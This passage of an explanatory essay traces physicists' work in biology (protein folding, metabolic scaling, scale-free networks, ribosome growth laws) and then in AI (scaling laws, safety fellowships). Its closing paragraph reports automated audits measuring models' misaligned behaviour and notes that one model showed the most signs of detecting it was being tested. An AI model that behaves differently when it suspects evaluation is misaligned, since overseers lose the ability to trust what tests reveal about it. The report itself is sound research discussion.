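But many of the simplified models that reproduced how proteins fold took the final structure as an input. They assumed that only contacts present in that structure attract, which guarantees a good funnel. Predicting an unknown structure would require very accurate values for the real energies. A folded protein is typically more stable than an unfolded one by only about 10 to 20 kT. This is the small difference between the effect of thousands of attractions and that of the freedom the chain loses, so slight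 errors in each can add up to the wrong answer. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research folded twelve proteins by simulating the motion of their atoms, but the largest had only 80 amino acids and the work required a supercomputer built for the purpose.

### AlphaFold

Since 1994, groups that predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give them the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 nanometres of their true positions, averaged over the four distances. A prediction that places 70%, 90%, 100% and 100% of them within those distances would score 90. John Moult, a founder of the contest, considers a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

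At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category, where its predecessor had scored just under 60 two years earlier. Its typical error in the backbone's position was 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, compared with 0.28 for the next best group. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting structure from sequence for single protein chains.

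AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating the chain's path down the funnel. It starts by collecting related sequences from other species. If a mutation at one position disturbs a contact, a mutation at the position it touches may repair it, so positions that change together over evolution are often neighbours in the structure. The network combines these clues with a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids, refines both repeatedly, and then places the amino acids in space. It learned from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Most came from X-ray crystallography, the method Kendrew used for myoglobin. Ferguson, LaFleur, Ruthotto and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* that AI breakthroughs in science have relied on data that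 researchers collected and curated, often for decades.

If position A in a protein touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. In 2009 the physicist Martin Weigt and colleagues used a model from statistical physics to separate direct from indirect links. They inferred the connections that would produce the correlations, much as one trains a Boltzmann machine. The first AlphaFold used the results of such a model as an input, and AlphaFold 2 learned from the related sequences directly. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, had studied physics and simulated proteins for his doctorate. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

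Statistical physics contributed to solving protein structure prediction mainly as a way to analyse data. The funnel theory explained why proteins can find their folded structures, but it gave people no method for predicting them, because knowing that the energy landscape slopes towards them is of limited use without an accurate map of it. The theory's success also gave little hint that a neural network could learn to predict structures from examples. The theory was good, but a funder who took that as a sign that physical simulation would win the contest would have been wrong.

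Some researchers reply that AlphaFold solved a different problem, because it predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the protein folds into it. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate shapes produced by AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experiments on how proteins fold. The programs captured some information about the pathways, but a trivial method based on features such as the length of the chain did better. In the same year James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold can assess the quality of a proposed structure even without related sequences, and argued that it has learned an approximate energy function. The two findings are compatible, because a network could identify the bottom of the funnel without modelling the routes that real molecules take to it. The final shape may be all that is needed to design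 a drug that fits a protein, but researchers studying why proteins misfold and clump together in Alzheimer's disease also need to know about the routes, and the older theory is still useful for that.

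## Universal laws for metabolism and biological networks, 1997 to 2019

Hopfield and Wolynes worked on particular problems, such as memory and folding. In the late 1990s two other groups led by physicists proposed much broader laws. One concerned how fast any organism uses energy, and the other how the parts of almost any network connect. Both were power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another:

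y = c x^α

Taking logarithms gives log y = log c + α log x, so a power law appears as a straight line of slope α on a plot with logarithmic axes. Scaling laws for neural networks usually have this form too. Physicists had found power laws in many materials at the point where they change phase, and explained them by universality. By the 1990s, statistical physicists were inclined to see power laws everywhere. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018), speaks of a "power law religion" in physics.

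### Metabolism and body mass

A large animal uses more energy than a small one, but less per kilogram. Sarrus and Rameaux offered an explanation in 1838, recounted in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026). Warm-blooded animals lose heat through their skin, so they should produce it in proportion to their surface area. Surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume, so metabolic rate should grow as the 2/3 power of mass.

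Max Kleiber, who studied farm animals in California, challenged the 2/3 law in 1932. He had 13 data points, from a dove to a steer, and the best fit was a power of 0.74. He later rounded it to 3/4, partly because that was easier to calculate on a slide rule. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another should use about 460 times as much energy under the 2/3 law and 1,000 times as much under the 3/4 law.

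The 3/4 exponent had no generally accepted explanation until the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology* (1997). They assumed that evolution has minimised the energy an animal uses to distribute supplies, and that most of this energy goes into pushing blood through a branching network that has to reach every part of the body. The network's smallest tubes, the capillaries, are the same size in a mouse as in a whale.

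Suppose that the aorta branches repeatedly until it ends in N capillaries. West and his colleagues argued that the total cross-section of the vessels should stay the same at each branching in the larger vessels, because a change would reflect part of each heartbeat's pulse and waste energy. If this holds throughout, the cross-section is proportional to N. They also argued that, for a network that fills the body, the number of vessels at each level times the cube of their length is constant. There is one aorta and there are N capillaries, so the aorta is N^(1/3) times as long as a capillary. The volume of blood is roughly the cross-section times the length:

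blood volume ∝ N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3)

An animal with 1,000 times as many capillaries needs an aorta ten times as long, and therefore 10,000 times as much blood. Blood volume is thus proportional to N^(4/3), where N is the number of capillaries. Blood is a roughly constant share of a mammal's mass M, so N is proportional to M^(3/4). If every capillary delivers the same amount, the metabolic rate is also proportional to M^(3/4).

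West, Brown and Enquist soon extended the argument to plants and single cells. In *The Fourth Dimension of Life* (1999), they wrote that branching networks in effect give life a fourth spatial dimension. In *Life's Universal Scaling Laws* (2004), West and Brown told physicists that these networks' shared features could support a mathematical theory of how living things are built and how they work.

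### Where the 3/4 law ran into trouble

The derivation also had problems. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), Dodds, Rothman and Weitz found that minimising energy doesn't lead to an exponent of 3/4. If blood flows steadily, the best network has a total cross-section that grows at each branching, and the exponent is 1. If it flows in pulses, the published equations imply blood vessels with walls of negative thickness, and a reasonable correction gives 6/7. Assuming a constant cross-section still gives 3/4, but then the theory no longer explains why evolution should have produced it. They also doubted that the number of capillaries limits an animal's metabolic rate at rest, since many of its capillaries aren't delivering oxygen at any given moment.

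The data were also weaker than their reputation suggested. Dodds and colleagues found that the values for 32 of the 67 mammals in an influential 1945 compilation were not raw measurements, and most of those 32 came from formulas fitted earlier. Another much-cited study used a slope of 0.73 because earlier authors had established that figure, and did not calculate the best fit. In larger and more recent collections, the exponent was 0.664 for 398 bird species and 0.668 for the 357 mammal species under 10 kilograms, both very close to 2/3. For all 391 mammal species it was 0.710, which is statistically incompatible with both 2/3 and 3/4.

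A likely reason is that the mammal data do not follow a power law. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) describes a later analysis that found a curve on the logarithmic plot, steeper for large mammals than for small ones. This would explain why researchers who studied different ranges of mass got different exponents.

When two biologists called the model "mathematically incorrect" and "biologically unjustified", Brown, West and Enquist replied in 2005 that the critics had misread the paper and made serious mistakes. The theory allows for deviations in small animals, whose networks have fewer levels. But according to Ilker and colleagues, it predicts the opposite curvature to that in the mammal data. Blood flows steadily in narrow vessels, where the theory gives an exponent near 1, and these vessels make up more of a small animal's network. The theory therefore predicts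 a steeper line for small mammals, but the measured line is shallower there.

The exponents also differ between groups. In the survey that Ilker and colleagues use, the best fits are 0.73 for mammals, 0.66 for birds, 0.80 for cold-blooded animals and 1.11 for bacteria and similar cells. In bacteria, however, the power law explains only about 3% of the variation in metabolic rate per gram. Metabolic rate is roughly proportional to mass across the 22 orders of magnitude from bacteria to whales.

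One of the best examples of 3/4 scaling within a species comes from a flatworm that has no blood vessels and can grow or shrink greatly depending on how much it eats. Its cells use energy at about the same rate whatever its size, but a larger worm stores more fat and other reserves per cell, so its metabolic rate per gram is lower. The exponent matches the theory almost perfectly, but its cause is different from the one the theory proposes.

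Kleiber's law is still a good enough approximation for mammals that vets and farmers can use it without knowing why it works. But a rough fit was not enough to establish the network theory, because it can't distinguish between the several mechanisms that give exponents between 2/3 and 1.

### Networks with hubs

In 1998 the physicist Albert-László Barabási and his group mapped part of the World Wide Web. They treated pages as nodes and counted each node's links, which is called its degree. In a network whose links are random, nearly all nodes have a degree close to the average. On the web, a few pages had enormous numbers of links, and the share of pages with k links seemed to follow

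P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

with γ close to 2 for incoming links, so pages with ten times as many links were about a hundred times rarer. Barabási called such networks scale-free because they have no typical degree.

In 1999 he and his student Réka Albert proposed a mechanism, preferential attachment, in which new nodes prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. Suppose that each newcomer makes m links. Once t nodes have joined, the network has 2mt link ends, so a node with k links has a chance of k/2mt of receiving any given new link. On average it gains

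dk/dt = m × k/2mt = k/2t

A node that joined at time s therefore has about m√(t/s) links. It has more than k links only if it joined before s = tm²/k², so the fraction of nodes with more than k links is m²/k², and P(k) is proportional to k^(−3). Extra processes, such as links forming between old nodes, can change the exponent.

Barabási's group then turned to cells. In *The large-scale organization of metabolic networks* (2000), Jeong, Tombor and colleagues used a database of chemical reactions in 43 organisms to build networks with substances as nodes and reactions as links. In *E. coli* γ was 2.2, the other organisms looked similar, and the most connected substances were practically the same in all of them. In a simulation of the *E. coli* network, removing random substances barely changed the distances between the rest, but removing the hubs increased them sharply. The researchers suggested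 that the design might be a common blueprint for all the interactions in a cell.

A chemist might object to this definition of a link, because the hubs include water and ATP, which take part in many reactions. Two substances that both react with water are close together in the network, but a cell can't necessarily convert one into the other in two steps. Later researchers tried to exclude such shortcuts, and *Study of the structure and dynamics of complex biological networks* (2008) cites an analysis of *E. coli* in which the average path was almost twice as long.

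In 2001 the group claimed that hubs are also essential to survival. *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* mapped which yeast proteins bind to each other and compared the map with 1,572 mutants, each lacking one protein. Losing a protein with five links or fewer was lethal about 21% of the time, compared with about 62% for proteins with more than 15 links. But only about 0.7% of the proteins, roughly a dozen, had more than 15 links. The reported correlation of 0.75 was between the number of links and the average share of lethal mutants among proteins with that many links, so it overstates how well links predict whether any one mutant will die.

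Most later studies did find some connection between how many links a protein has and whether losing it is lethal. The review *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* adds that a protein's importance seems to depend on the group of proteins it works with. If a cell can't live without a certain molecular machine, each of the machine's core parts is essential, and each also has many links because it touches the other parts. Hubs would then tend to be essential even if their position in the wider network didn't matter.

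### Keller's critique and the internet

Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist turned historian who had written about the authority physics lent to biology, published *Revisiting "scale-free" networks* in 2005. She argued that many different mechanisms easily generate power laws, so they are not special and do not indicate a common architecture. The economist Herbert Simon had described a version of one such mechanism, preferential attachment, in 1955. In her view, a network's structure depends on the particular constraints it developed under, so a biologist would still have to find out what those were.

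Two networks can have the same number of links at each node and still differ in whether they survive the loss of their hubs, as a dispute about the internet showed. In 2000 Barabási's group argued that scale-free networks survive random failures but collapse if someone attacks the hubs, and *Nature* put the "Achilles' heel of the internet" on its cover. Internet engineers, who knew how their network was built, disagreed. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, so the routers with the most links tend to sit at the edge, where they serve many local customers, while the core consists of fast routers with fewer links. Destroying a hub would cut off its customers but leave the rest of the internet working. Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, recall that the claim caused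 "significant confusion" among people who worked on the internet.

### A test on 928 networks

In many early papers, researchers identified power laws by checking whether the data looked straight on a logarithmic plot. The network scientist Petter Holme remembered squinting at the screen from an angle to judge this better. Judging by eye is unreliable because other distributions also look nearly straight over a limited range. One is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

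Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, replaced judgment by eye with statistical tests on 928 networks from biology, technology, society and elsewhere. Some networks had several lists of degrees, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. For each list, they found the range of high degrees where a power law fitted best, tested whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with four other formulas. They then sorted the networks by the strength of the evidence. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

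| Category | Main requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Not scale-free | meets none of the requirements below | 49% |
| Super-weak | no other formula fits better, even if the power law fits badly | 46% |
| Weakest | a power law is plausible | 29% |
| Weak | the power law also covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | γ is also between 2 and 3, and no other formula fits better | 10% |
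| Strongest | the same, for nearly all of the network's lists | 4% |

The log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of the networks. Among the biological networks, 63% were not scale-free and 6% reached the strongest category. Those 6% were mainly metabolic networks, so the claim Jeong and colleagues made in 2000 held up better than most. The full sample was somewhat lopsided, since 28% of it was fungal and slime-mould growth patterns, which spread over a surface and were unlikely to have hubs. Without them, the share of all networks in the strongest category rises only to 5%, although the share in the weakest rises to 40%.

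Barabási had already criticized the preprint in March 2018, pointing out that its method put no network built by preferential attachment in the strongest category. The rule about lists was part of the problem. In a citation network, the number of citations a paper receives may follow a power law, but the number of papers it cites depends on the habits of authors and journals, and there is no reason to expect that number to follow one. This was a fair objection. In the published version, Broido and Clauset tried accepting a network if any one of its lists passed. The artificial networks then passed, and the share of all networks in the strongest category rose from 4% to 18%, which is still far from universal.

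He also argued that nobody should expect a pure power law. Air resistance makes a rock and a feather fall at different speeds, but that doesn't disprove gravity. Real networks likewise combine preferential attachment with other processes, which distort the power law in ways that theory can predict. Clauset answered that watching 1,000 falling objects would reveal the effects of both gravity and air resistance, but no such pattern emerged from nearly 1,000 networks. I think Clauset's argument is stronger, because physicists can calculate air resistance separately, while nobody had measured the supposed distortions for most of these networks.

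Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, gave the defence a precise form. They allowed any distribution of the form

P(k) = ℓ(k) k^(−γ)

where ℓ(k) is a correction that changes very slowly at large k, as a logarithm does. By this definition, 49% of the undirected networks they examined had power-law degrees. They set the upper limit for γ at 5 and acknowledged that this was arbitrary. They also acknowledged that no statistical test can tell whether a finite network meets the definition, because the correction can take any shape at all up to whatever size the network happens to have.

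*Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) describes one camp that thinks of scale-free networks as ideals of infinite size and another that thinks of them as real objects. The looser definition is respectable mathematics, and for some purposes, such as estimating how easily an epidemic spreads, it may be enough to know that a network has large hubs. But the original claim was exciting because it seemed a testable fact about real networks, and the looser version loses much of that. The network scientist Duncan Watts called this change "shifting the goal posts".

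### Ribosomes and growth

A law about bacteria has held up better. Ribosomes, the particles that assemble proteins, also have to make the proteins in new ribosomes. Let φ be the share of a cell's protein that belongs to ribosomes, and λ the rate at which the cell grows. If each working ribosome makes protein at a constant rate, then

λ = κ(φ − φ₀)

where κ reflects how fast ribosomes work and φ₀ is the share that doesn't contribute to growth. Microbiologists in Copenhagen had found in the 1950s that fast-growing bacteria contain more RNA, most of which is in ribosomes. In 2010 Matthew Scott, the physicist Terence Hwa and colleagues turned this into a set of quantitative laws in *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression*.

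They grew *E. coli* on better and worse food and found that the ribosome share rose in a straight line with the growth rate. Mutants with slow ribosomes gave a steeper line, as the formula requires, because they need more ribosomes to grow at the same speed. They then slowed the ribosomes with small doses of an antibiotic. The cells grew more slowly but made more ribosomes, which gave a second straight line with a downward slope.

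From these lines they worked out that only about 48% of the cell's protein is free to shift between ribosomes and the enzymes that supply them. This led to a prediction about a different experiment. If a cell has to make a useless protein, and that protein takes up a share u of the total, growth should fall to

λ = λ₀(1 − u/0.48)

A useless protein that makes up 12% of a cell's total protein should therefore slow growth by a quarter. Scott and colleagues forced cells to make large amounts of an enzyme they didn't need, and growth fell about as much as predicted. The prediction required no new adjustable parameters.

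This law had several advantages over the other two. The researchers could take one strain and change its food, its ribosomes or its burden of useless protein, whereas a mouse and an elephant differ in many ways besides mass. Each constant had a physical meaning and was measured separately, as in Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve. The researchers could also use the law to predict how a cell would respond to interference, so a wrong mechanism would probably have shown up quickly. Nobody can breed a mouse with ten times as many capillaries, so West and his colleagues had no comparable test.

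It is also a more limited law, since it describes bacteria in steady growth and its constants differ between species. Later work by Hwa's group showed that ribosomes slow down on poor food and that many stop working when growth is very slow, so treating their rate as constant is only an approximation.

### Physicists and biologists on working together

In *Harness the Hubris*, published the same year as the 3/4 theory, the biophysicist Parsegian (1997) complained that physicists and biologists kept saying they needed each other but didn't train themselves to work together. His title suggests that he wanted to use physicists' confidence rather than get rid of it.

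Some years later the journal *Physical Biology* collected first-hand accounts from researchers, including West. Bishop writes in *Working at the interface of physics and biology* that many described long and productive friendships that began by accident. The biologist Bonnie Bassler and the physicist Ned Wingreen met at an airport baggage reclaim in Mexico and had worked together for more than 15 years. The physicist Herbert Levine was reading a book about a microorganism he studied when he discovered that its author worked in the next building. Athene Donald thought universities shouldn't leave such meetings to chance, and wanted physics students to learn more about biology. Kamal Shukla of the US National Science Foundation thought physicists were making a sincere effort to learn the language of biology, and that biologists should do more to learn the methods of physics.

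The physicist Robert Austin, by contrast, tries out his ideas on biologists and goes ahead if they hate them. He writes that "being unpopular and eating lunch by yourself is not necessarily a bad thing". But biologists' disapproval is poor evidence that an idea is good. They have been wrong about physicists' ideas, but they were right when they told Rashevsky that his cells were unrealistic.

These accounts come from people whose collaborations lasted, so they may make collaboration look more reliable than it is. Two of the three people who developed the 3/4 theory were ecologists, and two of the five people who wrote the metabolic network paper worked in a pathology department. Having biologists on the team did not stop either group from claiming too much. Scott and Hwa's group could change the cells and see within days whether the formula still worked.

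## Physicists enter AI, 2014 to 2026

A neural network is even easier to change than a bacterium, which is part of its appeal to physicists. In 2024 Yao Shunyu left a postdoctoral position in theoretical physics at Berkeley after two weeks to join Anthropic, and he later moved to Google DeepMind. In the profile by 周, he compares AI to eighteenth-century physics, when one person could still do both theory and experiments. Anyone with an idea can test it by training a model.

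Anthropic has the best-known group of physicists. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that he began as a physics undergraduate and chose neuroscience for his doctorate because it was the closest he could get to studying an intelligence. He joined a speech recognition team at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, then went on to Google and OpenAI. Jared Kaplan worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory, and Sam McCandlish on quantum gravity, until both turned to machine learning in 2018. All three helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Kaplan is now its chief science officer. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that two-thirds of its first 15 or so employees had doctorates in physics. Her brother Dario said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had perhaps 30 or 40 physicists by August 2023.

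Misha Laskin, a theoretical physicist from Chicago, worked on Google's Gemini models and co-founded Reflection AI. Jing Li, an MIT physics PhD, helped build several OpenAI models and is now a co-founder of AMI Labs. Jiang Xu left physics for OpenAI and then started a robotics company. He felt he had been born a century too late for physics, and repeated Dirac's remark that second-rate physicists could once do first-rate work.

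Unlike Delbrück, few of these people say they were looking for new laws of nature. They sound more like Szilard, who thought discoveries came faster in biology. Kaplan was frustrated by slow progress in his old fields, and Laskin suspects he lacked patience. These are the recollections of people who did well, so they are weak evidence of how often such a move succeeds.

### Scaling laws for language models

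The wave's main empirical result came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting some weights that turned out to matter. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

Their measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3. The researchers found that

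L = (N_c/N)^0.076

L = (D_c/D)^0.095

L = (C_c/C)^0.050

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants. Each formula applies when the other quantities aren't holding the model back. Doubling the weights lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

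For a given number of weights, varying the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few per cent. This resembles universality in physics. Kaplan credits his physics training with his habit of looking for the largest trends and describing them as precisely as possible.

Unlike the physicists who proposed the 3/4 law of metabolism, Kaplan and his colleagues could vary one quantity at a time, but they had no derivation of their scaling laws. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that people have "nothing but inductive inference" as a basis for expecting the trend to continue. Like Kleiber's law, the scaling laws are useful rules of thumb whose cause is unsettled.

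The laws also gave companies advice. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed budget can pay for a large model and little data or a small model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the lowest loss comes from

N ∝ C^0.73

D ∝ C^0.27

With 100 times the compute, a company should therefore make its model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much data.

### Why 0.73 became 0.5

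In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in a study usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained. They found that both exponents are about 0.5, so 100 times the compute should go into ten times the weights and ten times the data. One of their methods used the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little data. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since D is proportional to C/N, this gives

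N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

A later correction of the fit put α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, which makes the exponent 0.51.

By then developers had spent two years building models that were too large for their data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embedding weights out of N. These weights form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table because models of different depths then fell on a single line, whereas the number of layers seemed to matter when it was included.

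Omitting the table is harmless in a large model. By Pearce and Song's formula, the table makes up only about 3.5% of a model with 1.5 billion other weights, but half of one with ten million and more than four-fifths of one with a million. Many of the models in the 2020 study were that small.

The effect on the exponent is easiest to see in the smallest models, where the table is nearly everything. Let n be the number of weights outside the table. The table grows only as the cube root of n, so the total N does too. If the best amount of data is proportional to N, as in the Chinchilla study, then

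D ∝ n^(1/3)

compute without the table = 6nD ∝ n^(4/3)

and therefore n ∝ C^(3/4). So the Chinchilla rule, measured on tiny models without their embeddings, gives an exponent close to 0.73. As models grow, the exponent eventually falls to about 0.5.

Pearce and Song simulated the range of model sizes in the 2020 study and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla constants they used. They also trained five small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The DeepMind researchers had attributed the discrepancy to how the earlier study adjusted the size of its training steps, but when Pearce and Song tested this, the exponent changed only slightly, and in the wrong direction.

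The physicists left embedding parameters out of their count of a model's size because this gave a cleaner curve. This correctly revealed how little a model's shape matters, but it biased the exponent that companies used to plan much larger models. Within the range of the small models, the relationship only looks like a power law, as many of the lists of network links did. Another team was able to correct the advice within two years because it could train its own models to check it.

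Researchers are still revising the formulas. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares how well they predict the loss of models with a different ratio of data to weights than the models used to fit them. On average, the 2020 formula explained about 50% of the variation in loss and the Chinchilla formula explained 78%. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two formulas and reports smaller extrapolation errors than the Chinchilla formula produces.

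### Algorithms and compute in 2026

All these formulas describe the effect of scaling up a given training method. A better method lowers the whole curve, and the two physicists who led the 2020 study now say that such improvements have mattered more than scale. In December 2026 Kaplan published the loss of Anthropic's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training use so much of it.

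McCandlish added on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. The figure matters for regulation because laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for the strictest duties. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects capabilities to grow faster still as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

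Loss itself has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. The scaling laws cover only pretraining. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
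|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is weaker than o1 and o3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The ability index did not speed up nearly as much.

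### Fellowships and centres

Companies hire physicists mainly to build models, but a few smaller organisations recruit them for safety research. One is Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which pairs researchers, most of whom have a doctorate, with mentors who work on AI alignment.

PIBBSS ran a three-month fellowship in London in 2024 and published the results. The 12 fellows included a journalist, a biomedical researcher who found that features inside a language model occur together in uneven patterns instead of independently, and a University of Toronto professor who worked on singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of a model's best settings. Six of the eight mentors who gave ratings scored the outcome 7 out of 10 or higher, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper"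 in mechanistic interpretability. These results are respectable for newcomers, but the mentors were rating projects they had supervised, and nobody compared the fellows with similar researchers who hadn't taken part.

PIBBSS does nearly the opposite of the phage course, since each fellow brings a method from another field instead of learning a shared one. This makes it more likely that someone will try an approach AI safety researchers have missed, but harder to compare the results.

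In July 2025 PIBBSS, Apart Research and Timaeus held a three-day hackathon to interest physicists in AI safety, with $2,000 in prizes. Participants could build something or write a proposal. The organisers warned them that terms such as universality might not carry over to AI, and asked them to consider when a simplified model stops being valid. They expected most projects to make only incremental progress.

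Academic centres are larger but mostly have other aims. IAIFI, an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts, aims to use AI to advance physics and physics to advance AI, and safety isn't among its stated primary goals. The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation studies how neural networks learn, which could help safety researchers indirectly. People trained at such centres can move into safety, but they can just as easily join companies trying to build better models.

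### The case for recruiting physicists

Amodei's argument for hiring physicists depends on AI being a young field. He says people in biology need years to learn what is known before they can do groundbreaking work. But he thinks talented generalists often outperform experienced people in a new and fast-moving field, where prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage. This fits the view that physicists did well in postwar biology because the field was unexplored, but it implies that their advantage will shrink as AI matures.

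Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic could hire many physicists because its founders were physicists and knew others. He said the company has statistics showing that these hires worked out, but he gave no figures. Mathematicians or engineers might have done as well if the founders had known more of them, so Anthropic's hiring record isn't an argument for physicists in particular.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), comparing most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he lost them in the park. In his example, Alice works on extracting the information a model holds even when someone has tampered with the sensors that would show the truth. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and she leaves. Bob works on an easier problem,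 gets results and keeps his funding. Wentworth argues that the field fills up over time with people like Bob, whether or not the easy problems matter.

Wentworth thinks that people also avoid hard problems when they can't see where to start, but in his experience physicists can. He thinks the work takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his view, the field recruits too many ordinary science students because it relies on university clubs. He wants the newcomers to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they reward one another for progress on the hard problems.

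The selection argument is plausible, and it would apply to any field where results are easier to measure than their importance. The claim about physicists has less evidence. Wentworth relies on his own experience and on the people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference that would naturally attract researchers who believed they knew how to make progress. Such beliefs can also be mistaken, as Rashevsky's were about cell division, nerves and social classes, and Delbrück's were about perception. Wentworth's essay doesn't explain how a funder could distinguish physicists who can make progress from those who, like Rashevsky, only believe they can.

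Amodei had already taken the opposite view in 2023, when he said that a group of theoretically minded people had tried to work on AI safety apart from AI development, and that it "hasn't been that successful". He thought the methods that had worked were those that use AI to make AI safer. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in this conclusion, and Wentworth could reply that Amodei is counting the kind of visible results that come from working on easier problems. Hiring physicists won't settle their disagreement about whether work on today's models will help with much more capable ones.

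The record in biology gives some support to both. The isolation of Rashevsky's group counts against separation, as does Olby's finding that the influential physicists immersed themselves in biology. But the phage group also kept its distance from biochemists, and it did well on problems where an experiment could quickly show it was wrong. A separate community of physicists in AI safety would probably need such tests more than advanced mathematical skill.

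### Whether the physicists have made AI safer

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, Roberts, a physicist at OpenAI, compares physicists' present move into AI with the 1940s, when "the physicists went to the Manhattan Project". Critics of AI companies could use the same comparison against them, since physicists have so far advanced AI's capabilities at least as much as its safety.

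The scaling laws are the clearest example. They gave developers a reason to expect larger models to be better, and guidance on how to build them. In 2023, Amodei said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million and that he expected models costing several billion dollars by 2025. Safety research can also help developers build better models. According to Amodei and Midha, interpretability findings often suggest ways to improve models or make them more efficient.

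Amodei was asked on the podcast whether Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI who might later leave to build their own systems. He answered that many would have come anyway, as they went into finance 20 years ago, but admitted that some would not have. The same defence applies to the scaling laws, since a group at Baidu was working on them years earlier. Companies pay well for capability, so if one physicist doesn't improve their models, another researcher probably will. Fewer people are paid to work on safety, so a physicist who chooses it is more likely to do work that nobody else would have done. If so, this reasoning weakens the complaint about physicists who have already worked on capability, but it also strengthens the case for directing newcomers to safety.

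The companies' other defence is that safety research needs capable models. Anthropic's automated audits give this some support. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, on a scale where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

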